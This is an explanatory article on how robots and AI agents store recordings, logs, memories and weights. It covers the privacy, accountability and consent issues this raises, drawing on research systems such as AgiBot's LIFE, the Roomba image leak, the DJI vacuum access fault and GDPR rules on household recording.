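# Persistent memory and logging in robots and AI agents: privacy, accountability and behavioural drift

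## What a robot records and where the record goes

Persistent memory is information that a robot or other AI agent keeps after one task ends and consults during the next. Logging means keeping a time-stamped record of what the machine sensed, decided and did, so that people can inspect it later. Robot vacuums, warehouse vehicles and the first humanoid robots for the home do some of both, as do software agents that write code or answer mail. This raises privacy concerns because the record contains other people's rooms, faces and voices. It also matters for accountability, because the record may be the only evidence of what the machine did after an accident or a dispute. And it can lead to behavioural drift, in which a deployed machine's accumulated experience changes how it tends to act in ways that nobody responsible for it chose. The record that would explain a machine's behaviour is often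 one that somebody wants erased, and it may also have changed that behaviour.

### Robots, agents and weights

*From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety research by Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses "robotics" for the whole engineering field, including machines that don't learn, such as arms that repeat a fixed programme and machines that a person steers from a distance. It reserves "embodied AI" for systems with learned intelligence that perceive, reason, act and then perceive the result, which researchers may study purely in simulation. For questions of privacy and accidents, it is more useful to limit "embodied AI" to AI systems that sense and act in the physical world through a body such as a robot or a vehicle.

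An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools or a body. *What Should Embodied Agents Remember?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a typical agent works. A language model receives a task and the latest observations, picks a tool, receives the result, and picks again until it finishes the task. On a robot, each tool is a physical skill, such as driving to a room or opening a drawer, and a separate controller turns the model's choice into motor commands.

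The model's choice depends on its weights and its context. The weights are numbers inside the model, set during training by adjusting each one slightly to reduce the model's error on examples. The context is the text and images that the system supplies with the current request. Most deployed agents run with fixed weights, so once a job ends and its context disappears, nothing about the job survives unless another part of the system saved it.

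Wang and colleagues measured how much memory matters using a benchmark in which a simulated robot tours an office, a photography studio, a home or a clinic, and must later answer a question or fetch an object based on what it saw. The model solved 3 of 53 tasks without any memory and all 53 when given a hand-written list of the relevant facts.

Engineers can carry experience forward without changing the model's weights by saving information outside the model and putting the relevant part back into the context when a new request arrives. They can instead change the weights through online learning or fleet learning. Online learning updates a system from its own experience after it has gone into use, while fleet learning trains one shared model on data from many deployed machines and sends the update to all of them.

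### Four stores

One camera image can end up in a raw recording, a log, a memory and a set of weights. These four stores have different uses and readers, and treating them as one causes much of the confusion about "what the robot remembers".

A raw recording is sensor data as captured, such as video, sound or depth images. Anyone with playback software and permission can understand it. That permission may extend to more people than a home robot's owner expects. When 1X's humanoid robot NEO cannot manage a chore alone, a person elsewhere can take control through a live video feed from the home. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* describes this arrangement, which 1X presents as temporary. Faults can widen access further. Engadget's *Robot vacuums have a major privacy problem you should be aware of* reports that a DJI customer trying to steer his own vacuum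 remotely found he could reach roughly 7,000 others, because DJI's server had checked that he was a customer but not which vacuum was his.

Logs are kept for people to read. Engineers consult them when something breaks, and investigators may do so after an accident, but the machine does not normally use them to decide what to do next. Logs also tend to contain little detail. *Industrial ReMEmbR* (Yammine, Wahidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a warehouse in which clutter half blocks an aisle and robot after robot squeezes past. Days later, an operator sees in the daily logs that tasks ran slow but cannot find out why, because the logs contain no record of the scene.

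Memory here means stored information that the system consults when it decides what to do. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) presents a system whose long-term memory consists of ordinary text notes that people can easily read, with curated files for lasting facts, preferences and standing instructions, and dated notes for each day's interactions. Other memories consist largely of long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a person. Legibility and file format are therefore poor tests of whether a record is a memory. If an agent starts searching its own log for guidance, the log becomes a memory too, and anyone who then edits it is also changing how the agent will behave.

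Weights are the least legible form of stored experience, because nobody can open a model and point to the numbers that came from a particular kitchen. Recordings reach the weights through a company's servers, sometimes in large volumes. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, advertises a wireless link of ten gigabits a second through which its whole fleet can upload terabytes of data for continuous learning. Feng and colleagues divide a robot into four layers and place such uploads in the top one, along with the remote updates that robots receive. Through those updates, a recording made in one household can change a robot in another.

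Most of what moves between the stores is derived data, meaning the captions, summaries, indexes, inferences and trained weights that a system produces from a recording. A vacuum that uploads no video may still upload a good deal of derived data. Engadget reports that iRobot's connected vacuums may send room names, floor types, detected objects, the robot's movements and details of the Wi-Fi network, according to the company's privacy policy.

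Data derived from a recording can also come close to the original. In the warehouse system of Yammine and colleagues, the camera frames never leave the robot. For each three-second clip, the robot uploads 3 kilobytes of numbers for searching, 247 kilobytes of data from which a language model can later describe the scene, and a 300-kilobyte compressed version of the video, one-twentieth the size of the uncompressed frames. An operator can reconstruct and view the scene from the compressed version. The system also blanks the image patches in which it detects people. A warehouse worker's protection therefore depends mainly on how well the system detects people, since keeping the raw frames on the robot adds little protection.

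### Writing a memory and finding it again

Some robot memory serves only the current task. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a design that combines compressed video of recent moments with a running text summary of progress, which is enough for tasks of up to fifteen minutes. Persistent memory has to cover days or months, which is more than any model can take in at once. The system therefore needs retrieval, which selects stored items that seem relevant and gives them to the model with the current request.

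ReMEmbR, the single-robot system that Yammine and colleagues extended to fleets, shows the basic method. A captioning model writes a sentence about every three seconds of video. A second model turns the sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system stores the embedding with the robot's position and the time. When a question arrives, the same model turns the question into an embedding $q$, and the system compares it with each stored embedding $d$, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

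$$\text{similarity}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The items with the highest scores go into the model's context. In ReMEmbR, the agent can also search by place or time, and it can do up to three rounds of searching before it has to answer.

In Yammine and colleagues' formulation, the ideal answer $A$ to a question $Q$ would draw on the robot's whole history $H$. The system instead retrieves a small part of that history, $R$, and uses $p(A\mid R,Q)$ to approximate $p(A\mid H,Q)$. This works as long as $R$ contains what matters. If the search misses a record, that record has no influence on the answer, however important it was. The search may also wrongly rank a record first, and that record may then determine the answer.

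The writing step also loses information, before anyone knows what questions will be asked. The caption "A forklift in a warehouse" may be accurate but leave out whether the forklift blocks the aisle. This is the main technical reason designers like to keep pictures. Wang and colleagues compared the options by recording the same scripted events in different forms and then giving the model a request with no chance to look again. With short text records alone, their main model succeeded on 39% of tasks. Adding written descriptions of the camera frames raised that to between 56% and 60%, and storing the frames themselves raised it to 70%. Storing the frames together with a map of objects and their positions raised it to 75%.

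Increasing the permitted length of descriptions sixteenfold raised success by about four percentage points, which did not close the gap with stored frames. The longest descriptions also cost more, at 12.09 dollars per thousand robot steps compared with 9.30 dollars for storing frames, because a model has to write them. A designer who keeps only words to protect the privacy of the people in the pictures therefore gives up at least ten points of success on this test and pays more. However, one of the three models tested did no better with frames than with the longest descriptions, and all the scores come from simulation. The only physical evidence is two demonstrations. In one, a robot threw away a soda can and later fetched the fruit that had stood beside it.

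Many systems also revise what they have written. In *MEMORA*, Yu, Yuan and Zhang (2026) built memories from 45 hours of first-person kitchen video that 18 people had filmed. For each object that comes into view, a language model chooses whether to add a record, update one, delete one or do nothing. In a sample of 37,648 such choices, it did nothing in 46% of cases, updated in 44%, added in 8% and deleted in about 2%. Editing made the median person's memory about eighteen times smaller. A separate pass then looks for patterns across many episodes and writes down routines, habits and preferences. These entries are inferences about the person, but they are stored in the same memory as the observations. Although the memories in this study came from human video, the team also showed a physical robot planning from such a memory.

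DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, argues for a stricter arrangement. Users should be able to read an agent's memories, add to them, delete them and detach them from the rest of the system, but the agent should not be able to edit them at all. MEMORA's editor breaks the last rule, though it has some justification. Without updates, the memory would still place the plate on the counter after someone had washed it and put it away, and the system does preserve an object's earlier states when it writes a new one. But a model's records are weaker evidence if the model rewrites them. Correcting a single record also leaves the rules for writing, keeping and retrieving records unchanged, so the same error can come back, according to *BetaMem* (2026), a study of memory for embodied agents.

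### LIFE, a current example

In November 2026 the Chinese robot maker AgiBot published a design called LIFE (Lifelong Intelligence from Experience). Its report, *Learning to Live*, gives enough detail to trace an image from the camera to an answer.

The first component is a gate, a small model that screens the video so that a large one does not have to. AgiBot made versions with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights. By default the gate receives one frame a second and applies one fixed question to it: "Has a new event occurred?" It does not write out a reply. The system takes the model's internal scores for the words "true" and "false", $z_{\text{true}}$ and $z_{\text{false}}$, and converts them into a number between 0 and 1:

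$$p=\frac{e^{z_{\text{true}}}}{e^{z_{\text{true}}}+e^{z_{\text{false}}}}$$

An event begins when $p$ rises above 0.5 and ends only when it falls below 0.3. The gap between the thresholds keeps a fluctuating score from splitting one event into several. If $p$ runs 0.55, 0.45, 0.52, the system records one event, whereas a single threshold at 0.5 would have produced two. In the training data, a new activity, a change of state, or an activity that resumes after an interruption is labelled as an event, but the end of an activity alone is not. Someone at AgiBot chose these criteria, and the choice affects what every robot with this gate records.

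Frames that pass the gate go to the writer, a general-purpose model with 27 billion weights, which describes the visible events. Each description includes the time and references to the supporting images. A later pass processes these descriptions in half-hour blocks and links those about the same person, object, place or activity. The links let the system track, for example, a cushion as it passes from one person to another.

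For each image it keeps, LIFE records the time, the robot's position, the direction of view and the reason for keeping the image. Other fields can list the people the system recognised, the number of faces it did not recognise, and any object a user has registered, with its holder and owner. The agent answers a question by searching these fields, following the links and, if the text is not enough, opening the images.

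Keeping the images also allows the system to answer questions that nobody anticipated when they were taken. Suppose a robot photographs a corridor of office doors without recording the room numbers. If a user later asks for Room 805, a program can go back over the images, extract the text on the door signs and add it to the records as a new searchable field. AgiBot took this mechanism from its earlier design, *ReSight* (2026), in which a coding agent writes such programs when the existing tools fail. The team tested it on memories from a real robot's office patrols, with six queries and five attempts at each. Successful attempts rose from 12 of 30 to all 30 with the new tools. The system may therefore be able to extract information about a person in the footage that it did not record in its entries at the time.

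All of this happens outside the model. LIFE gains images, records and small programs as it runs, and it doesn't require updating the weights of the models that use them. AgiBot trained the gate beforehand on public video.

### Twenty-four hours in an office

AgiBot tested the whole arrangement on video that one of its A3 Ultra robots recorded from 9 p.m. on 21 October 2026 to 9 p.m. the next day. The video showed work areas, a meeting room, a pantry, other floors and some outdoor areas, with people arriving, meeting, eating and handing things to one another. The team built the memory offline from the recorded video, so the test did not cover a robot forming memories while it worked.

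The gate and a simple filter for unchanged backgrounds passed 256 windows of video to the writer, six of them from the night. The finished memory held 1,296 images. At the gate's default rate of one frame a second, a day contains 86,400 frames, so the system kept about 1.5% of them. That percentage is a fair measure of how selective the memory is, but it understates how much of the day could be inspected, because the agent could also go back to the original video for as long as the recording existed.

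It did so for one of the six test questions. A user asked who owned two cups left on a meeting-room table. The agent checked its timeline and the images from after the meeting, then went back to earlier video. One attendee had brought the green cup and drunk from it. The black cup was already on the table before anyone came in, and the agent reported that it could not establish who owned it.

LIFE answered each question three times and scored 29.5 points out of 30. A general coding agent with the same answering model, the full video and a set of registration photographs scored 24 and took sixteen minutes per answer, against 80 seconds for LIFE. When the team also gave the coding agent LIFE's finished memory, it scored 28.5. One of its remaining errors was a wrong conclusion drawn from that memory in one run, when it assigned the ownerless black cup to an attendee.

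Six questions about one day are a small sample, and the robot only had to answer them. The team notes that replaying a recording cannot test how a robot's actions change what it sees afterwards. Still, the test shows that a current system can sort a day of office life into names, objects and times, using models that a company runs on its own computers.

### The pill box

In the following invented case, a home robot can act on a wrong attribution like the one about the black cup.

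An older man lives alone with a household robot. A neighbour visits, puts a box of his own heart pills on the kitchen shelf and forgets it when he leaves. The robot's gate registers a new event, the system keeps two images, and the writer adds the note "The man's heart pills are on the kitchen shelf." The note is true, and it is clear alongside the images because the neighbour is the man in both. Months later, the older man, who keeps his own tablets in the bathroom, asks the robot to bring him his pills. Retrieval ranks the note first. The request doesn't mention a neighbour, so the model interprets "the man" as the man who is asking, and the robot brings him the neighbour's heart pills.

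The hardware for this is nearly ordinary. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* lists extracting individual pills among its humanoid's abilities, and carrying a box is easier. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* describes a system in which stored text can inform the plan but cannot steer the motors directly. That safeguard would not have helped much either, because the plan itself was wrong and the motors carried it out properly.

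By the end the neighbour's visit has left something in every store, provided that the maker also trains on video from its customers' homes.

| Store | What the visit and its sequel leave there | Who or what uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw recording | Video and sound of the neighbour with the box | The owner through an app, and the maker's staff if the robot uploads video |
| Log | Time-stamped entries: person detected, note written; months later, note retrieved, box grasped, box handed over | The maker's engineers, and perhaps an investigator |
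| Memory | Two images and the note | The robot's model, whenever retrieval selects them |
| Weights | A very small change from training on the clip | Every robot that receives the update |

The agent would have avoided the mistake if it had opened the two images in its memory before acting. They show who put the box on the shelf, but they also reveal private medical information about the neighbour. He is a bystander, someone the machine records even though he neither owns nor operates it, and he does not know the pictures exist.

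## What a moving recorder learns about the people around it

The neighbour in the pill-box case has lost some privacy, but it is hard to say when. The robot filmed him, other people could then look at the images, the system wrote a note about somebody's heart pills, and the maker may later train other robots on the clip. Each of these events needs a different remedy.

### Capture, access, inference and reuse

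Capture happens when a sensor records data about a person. Access happens when a person or another system obtains that data. Inference produces a conclusion about someone that no single observation contained. Reuse means using data for a purpose other than the one it was captured for.

Any of the four can do harm without the others. If a robot works out from the contents of a kitchen that its owner has diabetes, it has made an inference even if nobody reads it. A contractor who looks at a photograph of somebody's bathroom has had access, even if he draws no conclusions from it. In Brookings' *When robots are everywhere, what happens to the data they collect?*, security researcher Brittany Postnikoff divides the questions differently, into collection, transit and storage. Her division works well for finding leaks because it follows the data from place to place, but it is less useful for inference,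 which can happen without the data moving.

### Contextual integrity and the pill box

The neighbour's heart condition isn't entirely secret, since his pharmacist knows about it and the older man may too. Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity explains why he could still object to the robot's images. It holds that privacy is respected when information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from, so sharing information can violate privacy even if it was never secret.

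Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Interaction in Embodied Intelligence Demands a Shift From Static Privacy Controls*, list the five parameters that define such a norm. They are the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the condition of transfer, which the theory calls the transmission principle. "In confidence" and "only with permission" are typical conditions. In the pill-box case the neighbour is always the subject, and the other four parameters look like this:

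| Flow | Sender | Recipient | Type of information | Condition of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour collects his prescription | The neighbour | His pharmacist | Name and dose of a drug | Professional confidence |
| His host notices the box on the shelf | The neighbour, by leaving it there | The older man | A box of heart pills | Ordinary discretion between neighbours |
| The robot stores two images and a note | The robot | Anyone who can search its memory | The box, the neighbour's face, the time | None that the neighbour knows of |
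| The maker labels the clip for training | The maker | A contractor's employee | The same images | A contract to which the neighbour is not a party |

The type of information changes little from row to row, apart from the face and the time, but the recipients and conditions change a great deal, and the neighbour's complaint is about those changes. Under the theory, the older man is also a victim. The note reads only "the man's heart pills", so a daughter who searches the robot's memory for her father's medicines would conclude that he has a heart condition. The robot would then have given her false medical information about him because it attached the note to the wrong person.

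The theory is weaker where no norm exists yet. Its five parameters don't settle whether an owner searching the robot's memory of a visit is more like remembering the visit or having secretly filmed it, though they do show what the disagreement is about. People may also be wrong about which rules apply. Participants interviewed for *Is it always watching?* (Bell, Kwesi and colleagues, 2025) expected HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records, to cover a home robot used for medical purposes, which it currently does not.

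### Compared with a fixed camera and a phone

People who live with a fixed kitchen camera learn where its view ends, but a robot's view changes with its errand. In *It's like a pet. . . but my pet doesn't collect data about me*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave households a scenario in which a woman paces her room at night, dictating reminders that include balloons for a surprise party. The robot rolls down the hallway with its long-range microphones on, though it was sent to collect the bins and not to listen to her. Almost all the households proposed keeping the robot out of certain rooms or limiting its hours, but a robot parked just outside a closed door could still hear what went on inside.

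A robot can also recognise the same person on different days and in different rooms. A system such as AgiBot's LIFE, which indexes its images by who appears in them, can connect a sighting in the pantry with one in a meeting room. With two separate cameras, somebody would have to match the footage. This is a difference of degree, since a fixed camera with face recognition or the photo album on a phone can do some of the same matching. *Beyond Tasks* (2026), a paper on companion robots, points out that the perception that lets a robot adapt to a household also increases the amount and sensitivity of the data it holds.

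The third difference is that a robot can start a conversation. Erin Relford, a privacy engineer at Google, writes for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that people normally initiate their interactions with technology, by installing an app or typing a web address. A robot can approach someone who has done neither, and that person may not know whether software or a remote operator is controlling it.

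Some makers want people to form attachments to their machines. Mint's *House robots are coming* describes the Familiar, a furry, dog-sized robot that wanders from room to room, bonds with the household and logs information about its owners. The company says that by default the robot sends nothing to the cloud and asks permission before going online. This limits outsiders' access, but not what people tell the robot or what someone else in the house can learn from it.

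It is uncertain how much more people confide in a lifelike machine. Brookings argues that people let their guard down around machines that resemble a person or an animal, and cites a 2017 experiment in which students repeatedly let a robot posing as a delivery machine into a locked dormitory. That experiment was about access to a building, so it doesn't show that the students would have told the robot anything private.

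### Sensitive conclusions from harmless observations

Inferential privacy concerns sensitive conclusions that a system draws from observations that are not sensitive in themselves. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that sees a specialised diet, a glucose monitor and an insulin pen, and concludes that somebody has diabetes. The insulin pen alone is almost enough to support that conclusion, so an example in which no single item is revealing would show the problem more clearly.

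Suppose that over a month a household robot observes that the spare bed in the study now has sheets on it, one partner's toothbrush has moved to the other bathroom, the couple no longer eat at the same time, and an envelope from a law firm is on the hall table. A visitor who noticed only one of these would think nothing of it, but together they suggest that the couple are separating.

Bayes' rule shows how the evidence accumulates. Write $H$ for "the couple are separating" and $e_1,\dots,e_4$ for the observations. If the observations are independent once we know whether $H$ is true, then

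$$\frac{P(H\mid e_1,\dots,e_4)}{P(\lnot H\mid e_1,\dots,e_4)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\lnot H)}\times\prod_{i=1}^{4}\frac{P(e_i\mid H)}{P(e_i\mid \lnot H)}$$

Each fraction in the product is how many times more often an observation occurs in separating couples than in others. As an invented example, suppose 2% of couples are separating and the four fractions are 4, 3, 5 and 6. The envelope, the strongest single clue, raises the probability of separation to only 11%. All four clues together multiply the odds by 360, which raises the probability to 88%.

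The probability depends heavily on the assumption that the bed and the toothbrush are independent evidence. If one partner has started to snore, that would explain both, so the toothbrush would add nothing once the robot had seen the bed, and the probability would fall to 71%. A system that counts the two as separate evidence will be overconfident. If it writes "the couple are separating" into its memory, later requests may retrieve the sentence without any of the doubt, and it can do as much damage if it is wrong as if it is right.

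The chain of inference also depends on the robot's ability to move, record and remember. The clues were in four different places, one clue required the robot to tell the partners apart, and the robot could detect the change in mealtimes only because it had kept a record of earlier meals. Deleting any one image afterwards would not undo the conclusion.

Zhang and colleagues consider the core violation to be the creation and persistence of the new information, before anybody discloses it. Creation alone may not be a violation, since a friend who guesses that a couple are separating seems to wrong nobody. The machine's guess is worse because it persists as text that other people can search. A system that drew the conclusion to answer one question and then discarded it would be much closer to the friend.

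Their proposed remedy is to make the agent pay a price for intrusive inferences while it decides what to do. At each step it would maximise

$$R_{\text{task}}-\lambda\,C_{\text{privacy}}(s,I,a)$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ rewards progress on the job, $s$ is the situation, $I$ the inference, $a$ the action, and $\lambda$ a number that represents how much this user cares about privacy relative to usefulness. The agent would learn $\lambda$ and the cost function from instructions, corrections and hints, such as a person lowering their voice. This is a proposal without an experiment behind it, and it has some awkward features. The agent has to form an inference before it can price it. A record of which subjects make someone lower their voice is itself quite revealing. And $\lambda$ belongs to the user, so the neighbour doesn't have one. Zhang and colleagues list guests and conflicts between several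 people in a home among the unsolved problems.

### How people respond to robots that record

Two small American studies, by Li and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and by Bell and colleagues at Duke University, asked people what they feared about home robots and what they wanted from them. Neither examined what products on sale record. The studies reached nearly opposite results on the importance of movement.

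In July and August 2025, the Wisconsin team brought 36 people aged 3 to 67, from 15 households, into a laboratory furnished as a living room. They met a wheeled robot called Temi, which they knew a researcher was controlling. Each household marked on a plan of its own home where the robot could go, discussed at least two scenarios, and designed protections. Every participant worried that a roaming robot would compromise privacy at home. Some found the robot's presence intrusive whether or not it was recording.

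In March and April 2024, the Duke team interviewed 19 adults online who owned a smart home device and had used an AI chatbot. They read a description of a robot that combined the features of five robots on the market, and considered seven situations, such as buying it for themselves, for a child or for an elderly relative. About half had privacy concerns about its audio and video, but only a few raised concerns about its ability to move and map the home. Most expressed little or no concern about a robot for themselves, but most expressed some concern about one for a child.

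The two studies most likely disagree because their methods differed. The Duke team avoided the words "privacy" and "security" until the last part of the interview, and its participants had only a description of the machine. The Wisconsin researchers asked participants to design for privacy, with a machine driving around them and a map of their own bedrooms on the table. People may not think of movement until something makes them picture it.

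A larger study, *Privacy Communication Patterns for Domestic Robots* (Windl, Leusmann and colleagues, 2024), fits that reading. The researchers described twelve imaginary assistants to 90 people online and asked them to rate their concern about each on a 100-point scale. The descriptions combined four levels of movement, from stationary to free movement between floors, with three levels of ability to handle things. Concern rose with each level of both. Movement had the bigger effect, accounting for about 23% of the variance left over after the other factor, compared with 6% for handling. But each person rated all twelve descriptions, which differed in nothing else, so the design more or less directed their attention to movement. The survey therefore shows how people's concern differs when they compare machines, but not how much movement would matter to someone choosing a robot in a shop.

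Only a few of the Duke participants disliked the idea of a robot inferring things about them, and none mentioned that a model might memorise private details during training and reveal them to someone else. This is weak evidence that people would accept these risks, since about half the participants had never come across the term "social robot" before the interview.

The protections people asked for bring their own privacy risks and burdens. Most Wisconsin households wanted to keep each person's information from the others, and most participants thought the robot should do this by recognising people by face, voice or another bodily feature. Some also wanted it to use recognition to tell guests from residents, which means it has to examine a guest's face to protect that guest. One participant found the prospect of repeatedly telling a robot not to collect things "a little too much".

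A lighter measure is to have the robot indicate whether its camera, microphone or internet connection is on. Windl and colleagues ran focus groups in which 22 people came up with 86 ways to do this, then tested the ideas in a survey of 1,720 people. Most scored about equally well. But the survey measured what people thought of the signals, and people may still stop noticing a signal they like after a month.

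*Designing Robots for Families* (2026) is closer to ordinary life because its prototype worked with real families and their routines. The robot took few photographs, did much of its image processing locally and had privacy switches, and the team agreed with each family on where it could go. Some participants still found it intrusive. The team suggests letting families inspect what the robot has captured, which might reassure them or make them realise how much it has recorded.

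### The Roomba images

In 2020, workers in Venezuela shared at least 15 images from inside people's homes in groups on Facebook, Discord and other sites. Development versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum had taken the images, including one of a woman on the toilet and others of a minor. Eileen Guo, who investigated the case for MIT Technology Review in 2022, told Marketplace that the vacuums captured the images in the homes of people testing the product and sent them to iRobot's servers. iRobot then passed them to Scale AI, whose gig workers saw them while labelling training data. According to HotHardware, Scale AI received more than two million images from iRobot.

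According to *Your robotic vacuum is a witness* (Fradella, Grispos and Joun, 2026), the images leaked from the ordinary pipeline for training object recognition, without any break-in. iRobot had arranged every transfer except the last, when the images were posted. Only that posting broke the rules, and by then the images had already reached people the testers had never heard of.

The labels also covered more than a tester might have guessed. iRobot advertised the vacuum's ability to avoid objects on the floor. But the workers were marking cabinets, shelves and kitchen countertops so that the vacuum could recognise the whole room, according to the part of the original investigation in Newslanes' *A Roomba Recorded A Woman On The Toilet* (2022).

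iRobot replied that the images came from paid data collectors and employees, not customers, and that all of them had signed agreements. Both points matter, and the first means that the case is no evidence that customers' images leaked. But MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) obtained the general test agreement from half a dozen testers. It permitted the use of video and images for machine learning and never said that people would look at them. iRobot said that tests involving labelling had additional terms, which it declined to share. In the language of contextual integrity, the general agreement covered the type of information and the purpose but left out the recipient. Many testers said it was the recipient that shocked them. One had expected people inside the company to view his images, and had not expected to find that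 they had reached the internet.

### The Romo fault

A DJI fault gave one customer, a software engineer named Sammy Azdoufal, access to about 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, including their live cameras. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, recounts how Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how his own vacuum, a Romo, communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the token that proved he owned it. That token also gave him access to the other vacuums.

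DroneXL (2026) explains that the vacuums exchange messages with DJI through a broker, a server that forwards each message to the clients subscribed to it. Unless an access list restricts each client to its own devices, any logged-in customer can subscribe to everything. Azdoufal's program collected over 100,000 messages in nine minutes. Given a vacuum's serial number, he could find it, read its battery level and produce an accurate floor plan of the home it was cleaning. DJI pointed out that it had encrypted the traffic all along. The encryption protected messages on their way to the server, but it did not stop Azdoufal from reading them as a legitimate customer.

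Contrary to the popular account, DJI says it found the fault in an internal review in late January 2026, before two outside researchers reported it (DroneDJ, 2026). Certain DJI power stations had the same problem. TechSpot reports that, according to DJI, very few people had used the fault, nearly all of them security researchers. If so, strangers could have looked into thousands of homes but did so in only a few. That is still a serious failure, though it would have harmed fewer people than the headline number suggests.

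Checking which customer owned which vacuum would have fixed the Romo fault, but it would not have helped with the Roomba images, because the labellers were supposed to see those images. Blurring people before the images left iRobot would have helped, though it would not have hidden the Romo's live view from Azdoufal. Persistent memory makes both kinds of exposure more serious. Azdoufal could see into homes as they were at that moment, but the same fault in a server that stored robots' memories could have let him search months of past life in each home.

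### Cleaners and phones

One couple in Li and colleagues' study had doubts about a robot that recognised their voices, but decided the feature was acceptable after observing that their phones and smart speakers already collected such information. A more general version of this argument is that people already accept exposing their homes to cleaners and their lives to phones, and that a robot exposes nothing more, so they have no reason to object to it.

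Cleaners see nearly everything in a home. They enter bedrooms, handle possessions and draw conclusions, probably better ones than a robot does. But the household knows who the cleaner is, and the cleaner's memory fades and can't be copied. One participant in the Wisconsin study said that a friend might forget what they overheard, while a robot would not. She also saw an advantage in the robot, since its owner could delete the recording completely and nobody can delete a friend's memory, though this depends on deletion working as she imagined.

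For many people, a phone is a greater risk to their own privacy than a household robot. People take their phones to work, to the doctor and to bed, and phones hold messages that no household robot will ever see. But a phone spends most of its time in a pocket or face up on a table, where its camera sees little, and when it films something, it is usually because a person pointed it there. A household robot has to look where it is going, so for as long as it is operating, it captures people who have done nothing to start a recording.

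People probably have not accepted the existing exposure. One Duke participant called it terrifying to think how much the large technology companies know, then described it as part of a social contract with them. Bell and colleagues classify this as resignation, which is weak evidence that she would welcome more exposure.

Even if she had accepted it gladly, the conclusion would not follow, because the robot adds to the information already available from the phone and the cleaner. In the example of the separating couple, the fourth clue raised the probability from about 55% to 88%, so someone who is comfortable with three sources of information about their marriage can reasonably object to a fourth.

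The argument succeeds against anyone who thinks a camera in the home is intolerable in itself, and it is strong for a vacuum that uses its camera to avoid socks and keeps no pictures. It is weakest for the neighbour, who may well have accepted his own phone and may not mind his friend's cleaner, but neither choice was about the robot in his friend's kitchen.

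## Consent, purpose and time limits for recording homes and workplaces

Three data protection principles are relevant to the neighbour's complaint. Consent is a person's agreement to the use of data about them. Purpose limitation means that whoever collects data must state what it is for and use it only for that. Storage limitation means keeping data only as long as the purpose requires. Lawmakers developed these principles largely for forms and databases, where people know what information they are giving and to which organisation. A robot in a kitchen, however, records whoever walks in, possibly for uses nobody has thought of yet.

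### Whether the owner can agree for everyone

The owner's consent is arguably enough for a robot to record visitors in a home. Hosts set the rules of their homes, and guests who dislike those rules can stay away. Hosts also photograph dinners and remember what guests said without asking permission. If a robot had to get separate agreement from every visitor, people would soon agree without listening, just as they accept cookie banners without reading them.

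This shows that a host may decide what comes into the house, but it doesn't show that the host may decide what information about guests leaves it. Nobody thinks a host may copy a letter a guest left in the hall and send it to a company. Guests also accept the dog partly because they can see it. When they see a robot, they can't tell that it keeps images for months or that somebody in another state is watching. Telling them would be enough for many dinner guests, but it would help less with a plumber who has already driven across town and would find it harder to refuse.

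Parents normally decide for their children, but a child can't leave home to avoid the robot, and the recordings may outlast the parents' authority. Someone filmed at four may object at eighteen. Article 8 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law since 2018, covers children's consent to online services offered directly to them, so it may not apply to a robot that a parent buys for the housework.

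Under Article 4 of the GDPR, consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and a warehouse worker who fears losing shifts can't refuse freely. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in its 2020 guidelines that employers can't rely on consent for most data processing at work. The same reasoning applies to a carer whose employer owns the robot.

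An employer will usually have to rely on "legitimate interests" instead. This legal ground requires a real need for the data, and the worker's interests must not outweigh that need. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, customers may send the company service logs from Spot, its four-legged robot, and these contain raw sensor data. The company's *Stretch Privacy Notice* adds that logs from its warehouse robot may include camera images, and that the company uses the logs to improve its products. An employer could easily justify sending a clip of a robot falling over, but would find it harder to justify sending a whole shift's images of its workers to help another company improve its products.

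A person with advanced dementia may not understand a request to record them. A relative may have legal authority to answer for them, but the person can often still object by covering the camera or turning away. A reasonable rule would be to accept a refusal from anyone, but consent only from someone who understands the request. The robot must then be able to help without recording, so that people who refuse the camera don't lose the help.

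The owner's permission therefore covers roughly what the owner could have done in person, such as seeing the visit, remembering it and finding the cup afterwards. It is a poor basis for showing the visit to an operator or training other robots on it.

### Owners, makers and the household exemption

EU law makes nearly the same distinction. The GDPR puts most duties on the "controller", meaning whoever determines, alone or with others, the purposes and means of the processing. A company that handles data only on a controller's instructions is a "processor" and has fewer duties. The older man chooses the purpose when he asks his robot to remember where things are, but if the maker decides to train on the clips, the maker is the controller for that training.

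Article 2 of the GDPR exempts individuals carrying out a "purely personal or household activity", which would normally cover the older man's search for his pills. Recital 18, an explanatory note in the regulation, says the exemption does not cover companies that provide the means of processing personal data for such activities. The neighbour could therefore have GDPR rights against the maker but not against his friend, though national privacy law might still give him a claim against the friend.

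The Court of Justice of the EU limited the household exemption in its 2014 *Ryneš* ruling, which held that filming a public space, even partially, is not a purely household activity. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, had put a fixed camera under his eaves after repeated attacks on his house. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance opposite, and recorded over old footage when the disk was full. After somebody broke a window, the footage helped the police identify two suspects, one of whom challenged the recording.

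The ruling interpreted an older directive, but the GDPR kept the exemption in nearly the same words. A robot that films the pavement while it takes out the bins could therefore make its owner a controller, with a duty to inform passers-by. The filming could still be legal. The court noted that protecting one's property and family can be a legitimate interest, and Ryneš's recording had served that purpose.

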